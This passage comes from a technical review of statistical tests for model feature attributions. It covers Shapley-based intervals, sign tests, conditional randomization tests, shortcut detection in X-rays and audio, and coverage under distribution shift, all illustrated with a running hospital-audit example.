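An auditor of an installed model can avoid most of this machinery. The auditor can run the model on any mixture of records, so they don't need to estimate a regression function, and the average squared attribution is an ordinary sample average.

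### Conditional importance and the unread note

Gnasso tests a fixed model but removes features conditionally. A feature's importance, Ψ, is zero exactly when adding that feature never changes the best guess of the model's output, whichever other features are already included. The null hypothesis that Ψ is zero is false for the hospital's note, because someone who doesn't know the lab value can guess the score better after reading the note.

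When the note comes before the lab value, it explains 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 of the score's variance. When it comes second, it explains none, so its average is 1.28. The lab value explains 4 when it comes first and 1.44 when it comes second, so its average is 2.72.

| Summary | Lab value | Site tag | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared attribution, marginal removal | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional importance Ψ | 2.72 | 1 | 1.28 |
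| Average squared attribution, conditional removal | 2.08 | 1 | 0.64 |

A valid test of Ψ = 0 should therefore reject for the unread note, while a valid test based on marginal removal should not. Collecting more data would only make the disagreement clearer. The ranking also depends on the summary statistic. The note ranks above the site tag by Ψ but below it by average squared attribution, even with conditional removal.

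To get a confidence interval, Gnasso divides the data into three parts, estimates the dependence between features on two of them, and computes each patient's contribution to Ψ in the third. This is repeated until each part has been held out once. The interval is the average contribution plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The theory assumes continuous features with a bounded range, which excludes a site code because it isn't continuous and, strictly speaking, the normal distributions in the simulations because they are unbounded.

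With independent features and 500 records, the 95% intervals covered the true importance in 91 to 96% of 100 simulated datasets. Chance alone can explain most of that spread. The test also had good power. A feature with a coefficient of 0.25, alongside two features with coefficients of 1, was significant in 99% of datasets. When its coefficient was 0, the feature was significant in 5% of datasets.

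Coverage was much worse when two features were correlated:

| Correlation | Coverage, feature with coefficient 2 | Coverage, correlated feature with coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

In the simulation that resembles the hospital example, with a correlation of 0.8, coverage was 77% for the feature the model uses and 70% for the correlated feature it doesn't use. More data didn't improve coverage. Gnasso explains that the conditional distributions become hard to estimate when features are nearly redundant, and that the standard errors are then too small.

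A simpler reason may also be that the method averages over 30 random orders of the features, and the printed formula appears to use the same 30 for every patient. Among 30 random orders, the share in which the unread feature comes before its partner has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Since that feature contributes 2.56 when it comes first and 0 otherwise, this alone gives its estimate a standard deviation of about 0.23. The standard error leaves out this variation, and adding patients doesn't reduce it. An auditor with three channels can avoid the problem by using all six orders.

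This method has the same difficulty as Whitehouse and colleagues' method when reliance is exactly zero, because every patient's true contribution is then zero and so is the variance. In simulation, the test still rejected close to the intended 5% of the time, probably because the random replacement values add noise whose average is approximately normal. This result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

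### An exact test of whether masking hurts accuracy

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, avoid normal approximations altogether. AICO ("add-in covariates") keeps the fitted model and replaces one feature with a reference value, such as its average in the training data. For each test patient, it records how much the prediction loss rises:

$$\Delta_i=L\bigl(f(\text{masked record}_i),y_i\bigr)-L\bigl(f(\text{record}_i),y_i\bigr).$$

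The null hypothesis is that the median of these effects is zero or less. If so, each patient has at most a 50% chance of a positive effect, and there should be no more positive effects, on average, than heads in the same number of fair coin flips. With 100 patients and a 5% test, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis if more than 58 effects are positive. A fair coin gives more than 58 heads 4.4% of the time. To bring the error rate to exactly 5%, the test also rejects about a quarter of the time when the count is exactly 58. Giesecke and colleagues suggest reporting a range for the p-value instead of making this random choice.

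The effects also give a confidence interval for the median. With 100 patients, it runs from the 40th smallest effect to the 61st and has 96.5% coverage. The calculation requires independent patients and a continuous distribution of effects with a single median, but it works for any model and any sample size. Each patient's effect is a separate measurement, unlike the fitted curve values that Chandy and colleagues put into a t-test.

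Suppose the hospital's outcome is the model's score plus standard normal noise, the loss is squared error, and the reference values are 0. Masking the lab value then raises the loss for 75% of patients, and masking the site tag raises it for 65%. Masking the note leaves every prediction unchanged, so the change in loss is exactly zero for every patient. These zeros violate the assumption of a continuous distribution, but Giesecke and colleagues don't count zeros as positive, so the test never rejects the null hypothesis for the note.

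Like the loss-based attributions, AICO misses reliance on a channel when that reliance harms accuracy. For example, if the outcome depended only on the site tag, again plus noise, masking the lab value would raise the loss for only 25% of patients. The test also can't detect a channel that improves predictions for fewer than half of patients, however large the improvement.

Giesecke and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained with 19 features, 12 of which affected the outcome. With 500 test records, the 5% test detected all 12 in each of ten runs and flagged an irrelevant feature in 2 of 70 cases. With 100 test records, it missed some features, including one that it detected in only eight of the ten runs. An irrelevant feature was a problem only when its correlation with a relevant one was close to 1, because the network could then no longer separate their effects.

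The result also depends on how the auditor masks the other features. Two of the features affected the outcome only through their product. Neither was ever significant when Giesecke and colleagues masked everything else and added back one feature at a time, because the masked feature of the pair was at its average of 0, which kept the product at about 0 whatever the value of the other.

They also tested a model of credit card default on 7,500 cardholders in Taiwan. At the 1% level, the significant features were the repayment records for six months, marital status, sex and age. The medians for the last three were at most a tenth of those for the repayment records. US lenders are not allowed to use these three characteristics in credit decisions, so an auditor there would want to know about even a small effect.

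The monthly bill and payment amounts were not significant, but the model may still rely on them. Bills from neighbouring months probably overlap a lot, so when the auditor masks one, the others may supply most of the same information. AICO can mask a group of features together, which would be a better test for the bills.

For yes-or-no features, the method replaces each value with its opposite. The reference value therefore always differs from the patient's own, but the result for sex measures the effect of a wrong entry rather than a missing one.

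### P-values for a single patient

SHAP-XRT, the method of Teneggi and colleagues, adapts the conditional randomization test, which checks whether a feature adds information about the outcome once the other features are known. In *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, Salem (2026) runs this test using TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, to draw replacement values for the feature that are plausible given the other features. The test rejects the hypothesis that the feature adds no information if the outcomes fit the real values better than nearly all of 1,000 sets of replacements.

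This null hypothesis is about the data and doesn't involve the hospital's model. The p-value is valid only if the replacements come from the right distribution. On one synthetic dataset with a near copy of the relevant feature, Salem reports a false rejection rate of 10% against a target of 5%, but that is only two rejections in 20 tests. On another dataset with a near copy, the test missed the relevant feature in all five runs.

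SHAP-XRT asks about a fixed model's output for one patient. Take a channel j and a set C of other channels. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of outputs under conditional removal stays the same when the patient's actual content for j joins the content for C. The test has three steps:

1. Keep the patient's content for C and j, fill in the rest with a plausible draw, and record the output t.
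2. Keep only the content for C, and record the outputs of K plausible draws.
3. Compute the p-value as (1 + the number of these K outputs that are at least t)/(K + 1).

The p-value is small if the patient's content for channel j pushes the output unusually high. To detect a channel that pushes the output down, the auditor has to run the test on 1 − f.

Each bracket in the Shapley formula compares the same two situations. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, Teneggi and colleagues prove that if adding j to C raises the average output by γ, the expected p-value is at most

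$$1-\frac{K}{K+1}\gamma.$$

They also combine the tests for all sets C into one p-value, whose null hypothesis is that j makes no difference to any of them. Its expected value is at most

$$2\Bigl(1-\frac{K}{K+1}\varphi_j\Bigr).$$

This links Shapley values to significance only weakly. Even with unlimited draws, the bound falls below 0.05 only if the attribution exceeds 0.975, and the largest possible attribution is 1. For an attribution of 0.5 or less, the bound is at least 1 and therefore uninformative. This is true of every feature for the patient in their example, whose largest attribution was 0.35.

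This happened in an experiment where a neural network had to detect infected cells in blood smears, with the four quarters of an image as the channels. When one quarter contained the only infected cell, its attribution was about 1 and all eight of its tests rejected the null hypothesis that the quarter never matters. When two quarters contained infected cells, each got about 0.5. For one of them, the tests rejected in the four cases where the other infected quarter was absent, but not in the four where it was present. This is the OR model from the start of the audit. The null hypothesis was clearly false, but the attribution couldn't show it.

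The p-values can also mislead when an auditor compares averages of many draws instead of single outputs. With enough draws, any positive γ gives the smallest possible p-value, 1/(K + 1), even if the channel raises the output by only a millionth. A tiny p-value may therefore reflect a large number of draws rather than strong reliance, so the auditor again needs a tolerance.

Because the method uses conditional removal, it can reject zero reliance for the unread note. The exception is the test in which C contains all the other channels. Only channel j changes in that test, so if the model is deterministic, any change in output proves that it relies on j.

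### Several channels, and channels chosen afterwards

If the auditor tests ten channels at the 5% level and all ten null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 40% when the tests are independent. As with several conformal intervals, the auditor can divide the permitted error rate by the number of channels, which gives 0.005 here. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

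With many channels, this can be too strict. The auditor can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are false. Gnasso recommends the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure because it also allows any dependence between the tests.

When an auditor tests several channels by direct replacement in a deterministic model, claims of reliance need no correction for multiple testing, because replacing an unread channel never changes the output. The correction is needed only for claims that channels don't matter. To be 95% confident that ten channels each change the output in less than 1% of pairs, the auditor needs 528 unchanged pairs per channel, rather than the 299 needed for a single channel.

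An auditor who chooses which attribution to test after seeing the scores also needs to correct for that choice. If the auditor computes ten attributions and tests only the largest, its score may be the largest partly by chance. An uncorrected test on the same data would then overstate the evidence that the model relies on that channel.

Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, correct for this by measuring how unusual the result is among datasets that would have led to the same selection. They score each feature by how much it reduces the loss of refitted regression models, averaged with Shapley weights. Each score is a quadratic function of the outcomes. The method varies the outcomes along a line, finds the parts of that line where the same features would have been selected, and computes the p-value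 from those parts alone.

In simulations, the program selected two of ten features and tested one of them, chosen at random. When no feature mattered, the corrected test rejected close to the intended 5% of the time, while an ordinary test rejected too often. A Bonferroni correction for every possible selection was valid but very conservative, because it multiplied each p-value by 1,530. On samples of 40 records from eight real datasets, the corrected test rejected in 18 to 96% of cases and the Bonferroni test in 1 to 71%.

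The guarantee assumes normally distributed noise with a known variance. It also covers only one selected feature at a time, and the analyst must choose that feature without looking at the scores again. An analyst who picks the higher-scoring feature from the selected pair would need a further correction.

Shida and colleagues also point out that two correlated features can end up with the same null hypothesis. In a simple case with one linear term per feature, if the program had selected the lab value and the note, the null hypothesis for both tests would be that neither is related to the outcome. The note could then be significant only because the lab value is related to the outcome.

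For an installed model, the auditor can more easily solve this by choosing the channels with one set of patients and testing them on a fresh set. This needs more data, but it requires no assumptions about noise and works with any way of choosing the channels, including looking at a plot.

### Which conclusion each test supports

| Question | Test | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model ever use the channel? | Replace the channel in random records and hold the rest fixed | One change proves reliance. No change in 300 pairs means that fewer than about 1% of pairs are affected, with 95% confidence. |
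| Is the model's reliance large enough to matter? | Confidence interval for the average squared marginal attribution, with channels drawn independently | Average reliance is above or below the stated tolerance for records drawn this way. |
| Does the channel help someone guess the model's output? | Confidence interval for conditional importance | The channel carries information about the output. The model may not read it. |
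| Does the channel matter in the true relationship? | Confidence interval for SHAP summaries of the regression function | The expected outcome depends on the channel. The installed model may not. |
| Does the channel usually help the model predict? | AICO's sign test | Masking the channel makes predictions worse for more than half of patients. |
| Does this patient's content raise the output? | SHAP-XRT | The content shifts the output distribution, given the chosen set of other channels. This shows reliance only if the set contains all of them. |
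| Does the channel add information about the outcome? | Conditional randomization test | The channel is informative beyond the others, whichever model the hospital uses. |
| Does a channel matter if the auditor chose it for its high score? | Any of these tests on fresh patients | The conclusion for that test holds, after a correction if the auditor tests several channels. |

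## Finding shortcuts and re-checking after the data change

An audit can correctly show that a model relies on a chest X-ray without revealing that the reason is a mark in the corner of the film. It can also miss a shortcut that affects only a few patients, or one that disappears from the attributions when the auditor updates the data.

### A mark inside the scan

Suppose a hospital's model reads a chest X-ray and adds 2L + 3M to the risk score. L is the amount of visible disease and follows a standard normal distribution. M is 1 if the film has a portable scanner's mark and 0 otherwise. The mark appears on 4% of films, independently of L.

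If the auditor treats the film as one channel, its marginal attribution is 2L + 3M − 0.12, since the mark adds 0.12 to the average score. The 90% interval runs from −3.37 to 3.48, compared with ±3.29 without the mark. With 199 calibration patients, each end is typically off by about 0.3, so the auditor couldn't tell the two models apart. Swapping whole films between patients doesn't help either, because the score changes in nearly every pair whether or not the model uses the mark.

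Splitting the film into smaller channels can separate the mark's contribution from that of the rest of the film. If the corner with the mark is one channel and the rest of the film is another, the corner's attribution is 3M − 0.12 and the other channel's is 2L.

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) did something similar with sound. They built ten-second recordings from known sounds and asked five audio-language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether one sound came before another. They divided each recording into 20 half-second windows, silenced different combinations of them and estimated each window's Shapley value for the model's answer.

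Because they had placed every sound themselves, they could compare the attribution on the target sound with that on the other sounds, called distractors, and on the rest of the recording. They also adjusted for length. If a sound fills 20% of the recording and gets 30% of the total absolute attribution, its density is 1.5. A high density on a distractor would suggest that the model used a sound the question wasn't about. When the question is about a sound that isn't in the recording, there is no target, so the distractors are the natural sounds to check.

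In all five models, the target got more attribution than its length would predict, and the stretches without any placed sound got less. In recordings with overlapping sounds, those stretches made up 55% of the time but got 20 to 27% of the attribution.

But attribution in the right place didn't mean the model used the sound correctly. In 67 to 73% of wrong answers, the target still had a density above 1. When Morais and colleagues edited a recording so that the correct answer changed, the most responsive model changed its answer in 46% of cases and the least responsive in 23%. They estimated the Shapley values from only five random orders of the windows, so they drew conclusions from averages over thousands of questions rather than from single recordings.

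Smaller channels help only if one of them contains the cue and little else. Half-second windows can't isolate a hum that runs through the whole recording, and cutting up a film can't isolate the overall brightness of one manufacturer's scanner. For cues like these, the auditor has to edit the cue directly, for example by filtering out the hum or adjusting the brightness.

### A mark on few scans

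Even when the mark has its own channel, the population interval can exclude its effect, as it did for the shortcut in the small clinic. That shortcut's attribution is −0.12 for the 96% of patients without it and 2.88 for the 4% with it, so the population interval is the single point −0.12.

A real calibration set may give a different result. With 199 patients, the upper end is the 190th smallest attribution, so it rises to 2.88 if at least ten patients have the mark, which happens in about 28% of calibration sets. Two auditors who follow the same procedure could therefore form opposite impressions of the mark.

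A more direct test is to flip the mark on every film, adding it where it is absent and removing it where it is present. Every score then changes by 3, however rare the mark is, so a single film is enough to prove that the model relies on it. The sign test of Giesecke and colleagues also flips yes-or-no features, but it checks only whether predictions get worse.

Swapping the corners of randomly paired films is less sensitive. The score changes only if exactly one of the two films has the mark, which happens in 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 7.7%, of pairs. A test with 300 pairs would still detect this easily, but it would usually miss a mark that appears on one film in 10,000.

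To flip the mark, the auditor has to know about it. Otherwise, the most extreme attributions are the best place to start.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether attributions expose shortcuts by training a model to use a known one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained models to classify bone age. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of predictions to the associated class. They tested gradient-based attributions, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, but no Shapley method.

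When an X-ray contained the tag, the attribution maps highlighted it, but they also partly highlighted it for models that didn't use it. The maps were compared with an ideal map showing only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, and maps from models that didn't scored 0.46 to 0.61. The methods worked poorly for a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

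Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend models for use. Participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts didn't reliably reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the participants who saw scores for named concepts did.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain information people can't see. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations. Using attribution maps for images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the classifier learned from 140 models whose shortcuts were known,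 whereas an auditor usually has one model and doesn't know whether it uses a shortcut.

Some shortcuts are invisible in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* notes that neural networks can classify sex and race from brain MRI, although clinicians generally can't identify the features involved. The paper therefore proposes a quantitative audit of attribution maps that doesn't depend on someone recognising the cue.

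*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) planted watermarks as a shortcut in pictures used to train a model to tell horses from zebras, and varied how many pictures had one. With watermarks in 25% of images, accuracy changed by only 3.6%, but the watermark had an average attribution rank of about 2.3 among 12 image segments. At higher rates, the change in accuracy grew to 50%, while the rank improved only to 1.5. The rank therefore exposed the shortcut while the change in accuracy was still small, but it was a poor measure of how strongly the model relied on the watermark.

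*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that the share of the strongest attribution inside a planted patch rose as the patch became more common in training.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, cast doubt on such successes by adding comparison models. They trained models to tell cats from dogs using three sets of photographs. In the first set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark. In the second, half of each did, and the third had no watermarks.

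The models trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher dog score than a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Yet all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of how the model had been trained. For Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, the presence of a watermark explained 63% of the variation in this importance, while whether the training watermarks had been informative explained only 2%.

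Clark and colleagues ask whether attributions reveal what a model learned in training, which is a different question from whether the model relies on a feature. The models trained without watermarks also did worse when most dog pictures had one, with AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.85. The watermark was affecting their outputs, so some of the attribution to it may have been correct.

In a further experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, the researchers reversed the colour coding so that darker pixels had higher numbers, then repeated the training. The images looked the same and the models performed about as well, but Gradient SHAP now gave the area less importance with a watermark than without one.

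Other methods have done better. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the rate of a planted shortcut and checked whether attributions to genuine concepts fell as accuracy on clean images fell. For the paper's own method, the correlation between these attributions and accuracy was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. None of the three variants of a competing method worked reliably on both datasets.

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, studied rare shortcuts by planting a small corner marker in 2% of digit images and a hospital marker in 6% of chest X-ray studies, which also included text reports. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), generates edits to the image and text that change the prediction, then uses them as replacement content. It reports separate contributions for the image, the text and their interaction, and flags inputs with unusual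 contributions.

The table shows how well unusual attributions separated inputs where the model followed a shortcut from inputs without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The digit results also include a shortcut planted in the text.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 |
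| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 |

MM-SHAP and KernelSHAP score small pieces of the input, and those scores have to be added up to get totals for the image and the text. InterSHAP and CMA score the image and the text as whole channels, which may explain why they detected the shortcuts so much better. CMA also located the hospital marker more accurately than KernelSHAP, with an overlap of 0.84 against 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. In the X-ray example from Hasić and colleagues, removing the marker changed the prediction from abnormal to normal.

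These results come from very small test groups, with at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray studies each. The approach also depends on the shortcut being rare. CMA compares each input with its 25th nearest neighbour in a reference population, which had 100 inputs for the X-rays. If 30 of those inputs followed the same shortcut, they would have enough close neighbours to look normal. Hasić and colleagues warn that common shortcuts may go undetected for this reason.

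### When the data change

Now suppose the hospital group starts using its original model, f = 2A + B, at a new site where the tag B always equals 2. Against the old background data, the tag's attribution is 2 for every patient. This falls outside the old interval of ±1.645, so the interval's coverage drops from 90% to zero.

The natural fix, collecting background data from the new site, makes the attribution 0, because every replacement tag is then also 2. A recalibrated interval would be [0, 0], with perfect coverage, although the model still adds 2 to every score because of the tag. The average squared attribution is also 0, and swapping tags between patients at the site never changes the output.

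A change in how channels depend on each other can make the model appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose the correlation between the lab value and the note falls from 0.8 to 0, perhaps because doctors now write their notes before seeing the lab result. Under conditional removal, the note's attribution falls from 0.8C to 0 once the replacement data is updated, even though the model never used the note.

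The table shows the attributions at the new site and, in brackets, how many fall inside the interval from the old site.

| Change and channel | Old replacement data | New replacement data |
|---|---|---|
| Tag always 2: site tag, marginal | 2 (0%) | 0 (100%) |
| Correlation now 0: lab value, conditional | 2A − 0.8C (73%) | 2A (76%) |
| Correlation now 0: note, conditional | 0.8C (90%) | 0 (100%) |

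An auditor should therefore keep the old background data and report results for both the old and new data. The old data show how the site's content shifts the scores compared with the original patients, while the new data show what distinguishes patients within the site. To test whether the model relies on the tag, the auditor also needs to try tag values that don't occur at the new site.

### Weighted conformal intervals

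If the new patients differ from the old ones in a known way, the auditor can adjust the interval by giving more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new ones. Each patient's weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{how common input }x\text{ is in the new data}}{\text{how common it is in the old data}}.$$

Suppose the share of films with the scanner mark rises from 4% to 40%. Each marked patient gets a weight of 0.40/0.04 = 10, and each of the others gets 0.60/0.96 = 0.625. If 8 of the 199 calibration patients have the mark, they now carry about 40% of the total weight, up from 4%. When the auditor takes the 5th and 95th percentiles using these weights, the interval widens from the single point −0.12 to the range −0.12 to 2.88.

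The new patient also gets a weight. The method treats their attribution as unknown, so that attribution counts as if it were beyond either end. If this patient's share of the total weight exceeds 5%, the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide.

The auditor has to know the weights, at least up to a constant factor. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Tibshirani and colleagues on the case where the shift is known. If the auditor estimates the weights, errors in the estimates can reduce coverage.

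The old data must also include enough patients like the new ones. If the average site tag rises by one standard deviation, the 199 calibration patients provide roughly as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. With a rise of two standard deviations, this drops to about 4. If the tag always equals 2, weighting can't help, because none of the old patients has exactly that value.

Finally, the distribution of attributions for a given input must stay the same. This is always true for attributions of a fixed model's output with fixed background data, but an auditor who has the new records can compute those attributions directly. Weighting is more useful when the auditor knows only a summary of the new records, such as the share of marked films, or when the attributions depend on outcomes that aren't known yet.

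Loss-based attributions are in this second group. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy and colleagues prove a coverage lemma that allows the mix of inputs to change but requires that the outcome still depend on the inputs in the same way.

If that relationship changes, weighting can't correct the interval. Suppose the outcome was 2A + B plus noise at the old site but is only B plus noise at the new one. With squared error and marginal removal, the lab value's average loss-based attribution for the deployed model falls from 4 to −4. The patients' records have the same distribution at both sites, so all the weights are 1 and the interval doesn't change. The attributions of the model's output are still 2A, B and 0.

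Loss-based attributions can change even when the patients and the model stay the same, for instance if the new site records diagnoses differently. An auditor should check how the site defines its labels before concluding that the model caused the change.

### Coverage drops during COVID-19

Lee examined how much coverage real models lost when the data changed. Coverage is how often a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers, includes the right one. Lee used data from before February 2020 to train eight gradient-boosted models, which combine many decision trees trained one after another. The models predicted details of business orders, such as payment terms or shipping conditions. Lee then calibrated their prediction sets for 90% coverage on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on later data.

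Lee also computed each model's "SHAP concentration", which is the top feature's share of the total average absolute attribution. The table gives averages over 50 training runs.

| What the model predicted | SHAP concentration | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 50.7% | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 91.2% | 72.7% |
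| Sales group | 47.3% | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Trade terms, per item | 28.9% | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 23.9% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Trade terms, per order | 23.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% |

SHAP concentration had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the drop in coverage, or 0.85 when Lee added eight tasks from other fields. Standard tests for data changes flagged all eight business tasks, but the test results had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the size of the drop.

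Some of the worst failures probably involved a shortcut. The main feature for shipping conditions and sales group was a document number, and only 2% of its values appeared in both the training and test data. But new document numbers are unlikely to explain everything. When Lee repeated the analysis with data from 2018 and 2019, the drops were 6 to 143 times smaller.

Lee's study concerns prediction sets, not intervals for attributions. SHAP concentration is only a rough warning sign. Lee suggests looking more closely at models with concentration above 40%, but chose this threshold using the same eight business tasks. The sales office model exceeded it but lost almost no coverage. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43).

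A high concentration doesn't show that the dominant feature is a shortcut either. In the hospital's model, the lab value accounts for 67% of the total average absolute attribution, but the suspected shortcut is the site tag.

Updating the intervals as new data arrived restored much of the lost coverage, but often by making the prediction sets too large to be useful. For sales group, the sets included 74 to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Retraining every quarter raised coverage for shipping conditions by 19 percentage points but barely helped for sales group.

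### Monitoring a model in use

An auditor who repeatedly checks a deployed model needs a test that accounts for the repetition. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes teams that rerun an ordinary 5% test whenever a new observation arrives. The chance of a false alarm then grows with every check, as it does when more channels are tested.

Sequential tests use e-values to limit false alarms when the auditor checks repeatedly. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor computes one for each new patient, given everything seen so far, and multiplies the e-values together. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the auditor checks.

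For example, an auditor could monitor how often new attributions miss, meaning they fall outside the old interval. With 199 calibration patients, coverage is at least 85% for about 98% of calibration sets, so a reasonable null hypothesis is that at most 15% of attributions miss. The auditor keeps a running total that starts at 1, multiplying it by 2 after each miss and by 0.7/0.85 (about 0.82) after each attribution inside the interval. At the site where the tag always equals 2, every attribution misses, so the total reaches 32 after five patients and triggers the alarm. This test requires no diagnoses, but it does require the old background data, because with new background data every attribution would be 0 and the alarm would not be triggered.

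Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, instead test whether a channel adds information about the outcome. For each patient, they replace the channel with a draw that is plausible given the other channels, and compare the model's losses. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, one of their e-values is

$$E=1+\lambda\,\bigl[\text{loss with the replacement}-\text{loss with the actual content}\bigr],$$

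where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the test reacts. If the channel adds no information, the actual content and the replacement are interchangeable, so the expected difference is zero. With λ = 0.5 and a replacement that raises every patient's loss by 0.2, the total grows by 10% per patient and passes 20 after 32 patients.

Reyero-Lobo and colleagues tried several such tests on HIV mutations and drug resistance. All detected a mutation with a large effect, most detected one with a small effect, and none flagged a mutation considered unimportant.

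Like the conditional randomization test, this test is about the outcome and can miss a channel that the model relies on. It also needs an accurate model of how the channels depend on each other.

If that dependence model is wrong, false alarms become more likely. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues show that the increase is small when the prediction model learns to ignore an uninformative channel. But the hospital's model is fixed and can't learn to ignore a channel it already uses, so errors in the replacements are a bigger problem for the audit.

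Other sequential tests monitor whether a model's predictions are still accurate. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether differences in the risk predicted by credit models still match differences in defaults, without reacting to a change in the overall default rate. A similar test could detect that the site tag no longer predicts illness, which attributions of the model's output can't show.

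Sequential tests can also be too sensitive for real data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), change detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting how often a monitor raises alarms on clean data. The hospital should therefore test its monitor on a period when nothing important changed before acting on its alarms.

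## Checking the attributions against direct interventions on the model

An interval or a test for an attribution helps an auditor only if the attribution predicts how the model responds to changes, which even exact attributions can fail to do.

### An attribution of zero where the model responds

Suppose a model receives a single channel x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and outputs f(x) = x². When the channel is absent, the average output is 1. A patient with x = 1 also has an output of 1, so the attribution is

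φ = 1² − 1 = 0.

But the slope of f at x = 1 is 2, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output from 1 to 1.21. For a patient with x = 0.5, the attribution is −0.75, even though raising x raises the output.

This patient's attribution is exactly 0, and the interval [0, 0] is certain to contain it. A better interval can't help because there is no error to measure.

If the auditor replaces x = 1 with values from other patients, some raise the output and others lower it, and the changes average to zero. About 95% of the replacements change the output by more than 0.1, so an auditor who tried a few would see that the model uses the channel.

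Two other models have the same attribution at x = 1, and one of them ignores the channel:

| Model | Output at x = 1 | Average output | Attribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, whatever x is | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 − x² | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether raising x raises the output, lowers it or does nothing.

### A general impossibility theorem

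Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness, or efficiency: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the background data.
- Linearity: if the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

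SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that some background data lie outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

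Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the output changes when the feature moves by up to δ from the patient's value. The null hypothesis is that the output stays constant, and the alternative is some particular change. The analyst's rule turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision among all models for which the null hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct decision among all models for which the alternative is true. The theorem is

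$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

An analyst who ignores the model and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. "No better than random guessing" means that no rule based on the attributions can guarantee more than this. For example, among the three models above, a rule that rejects with probability 0.7 when the attribution is 0 has a 70% chance of being right about x² but only a 30% chance for the model that ignores x.

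The general proof shows how to construct such models for any attribution and any local behaviour. The model is kept the same near the patient and changed further away, which shifts its average output and therefore the attribution. For example, adding 10 to x² whenever x is below −1 changes the attribution at x = 1 from 0 to about −1.59, while the slope there stays at 2.

People do read attributions in the way the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival comparison.

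### Eight datasets, and repeated queries

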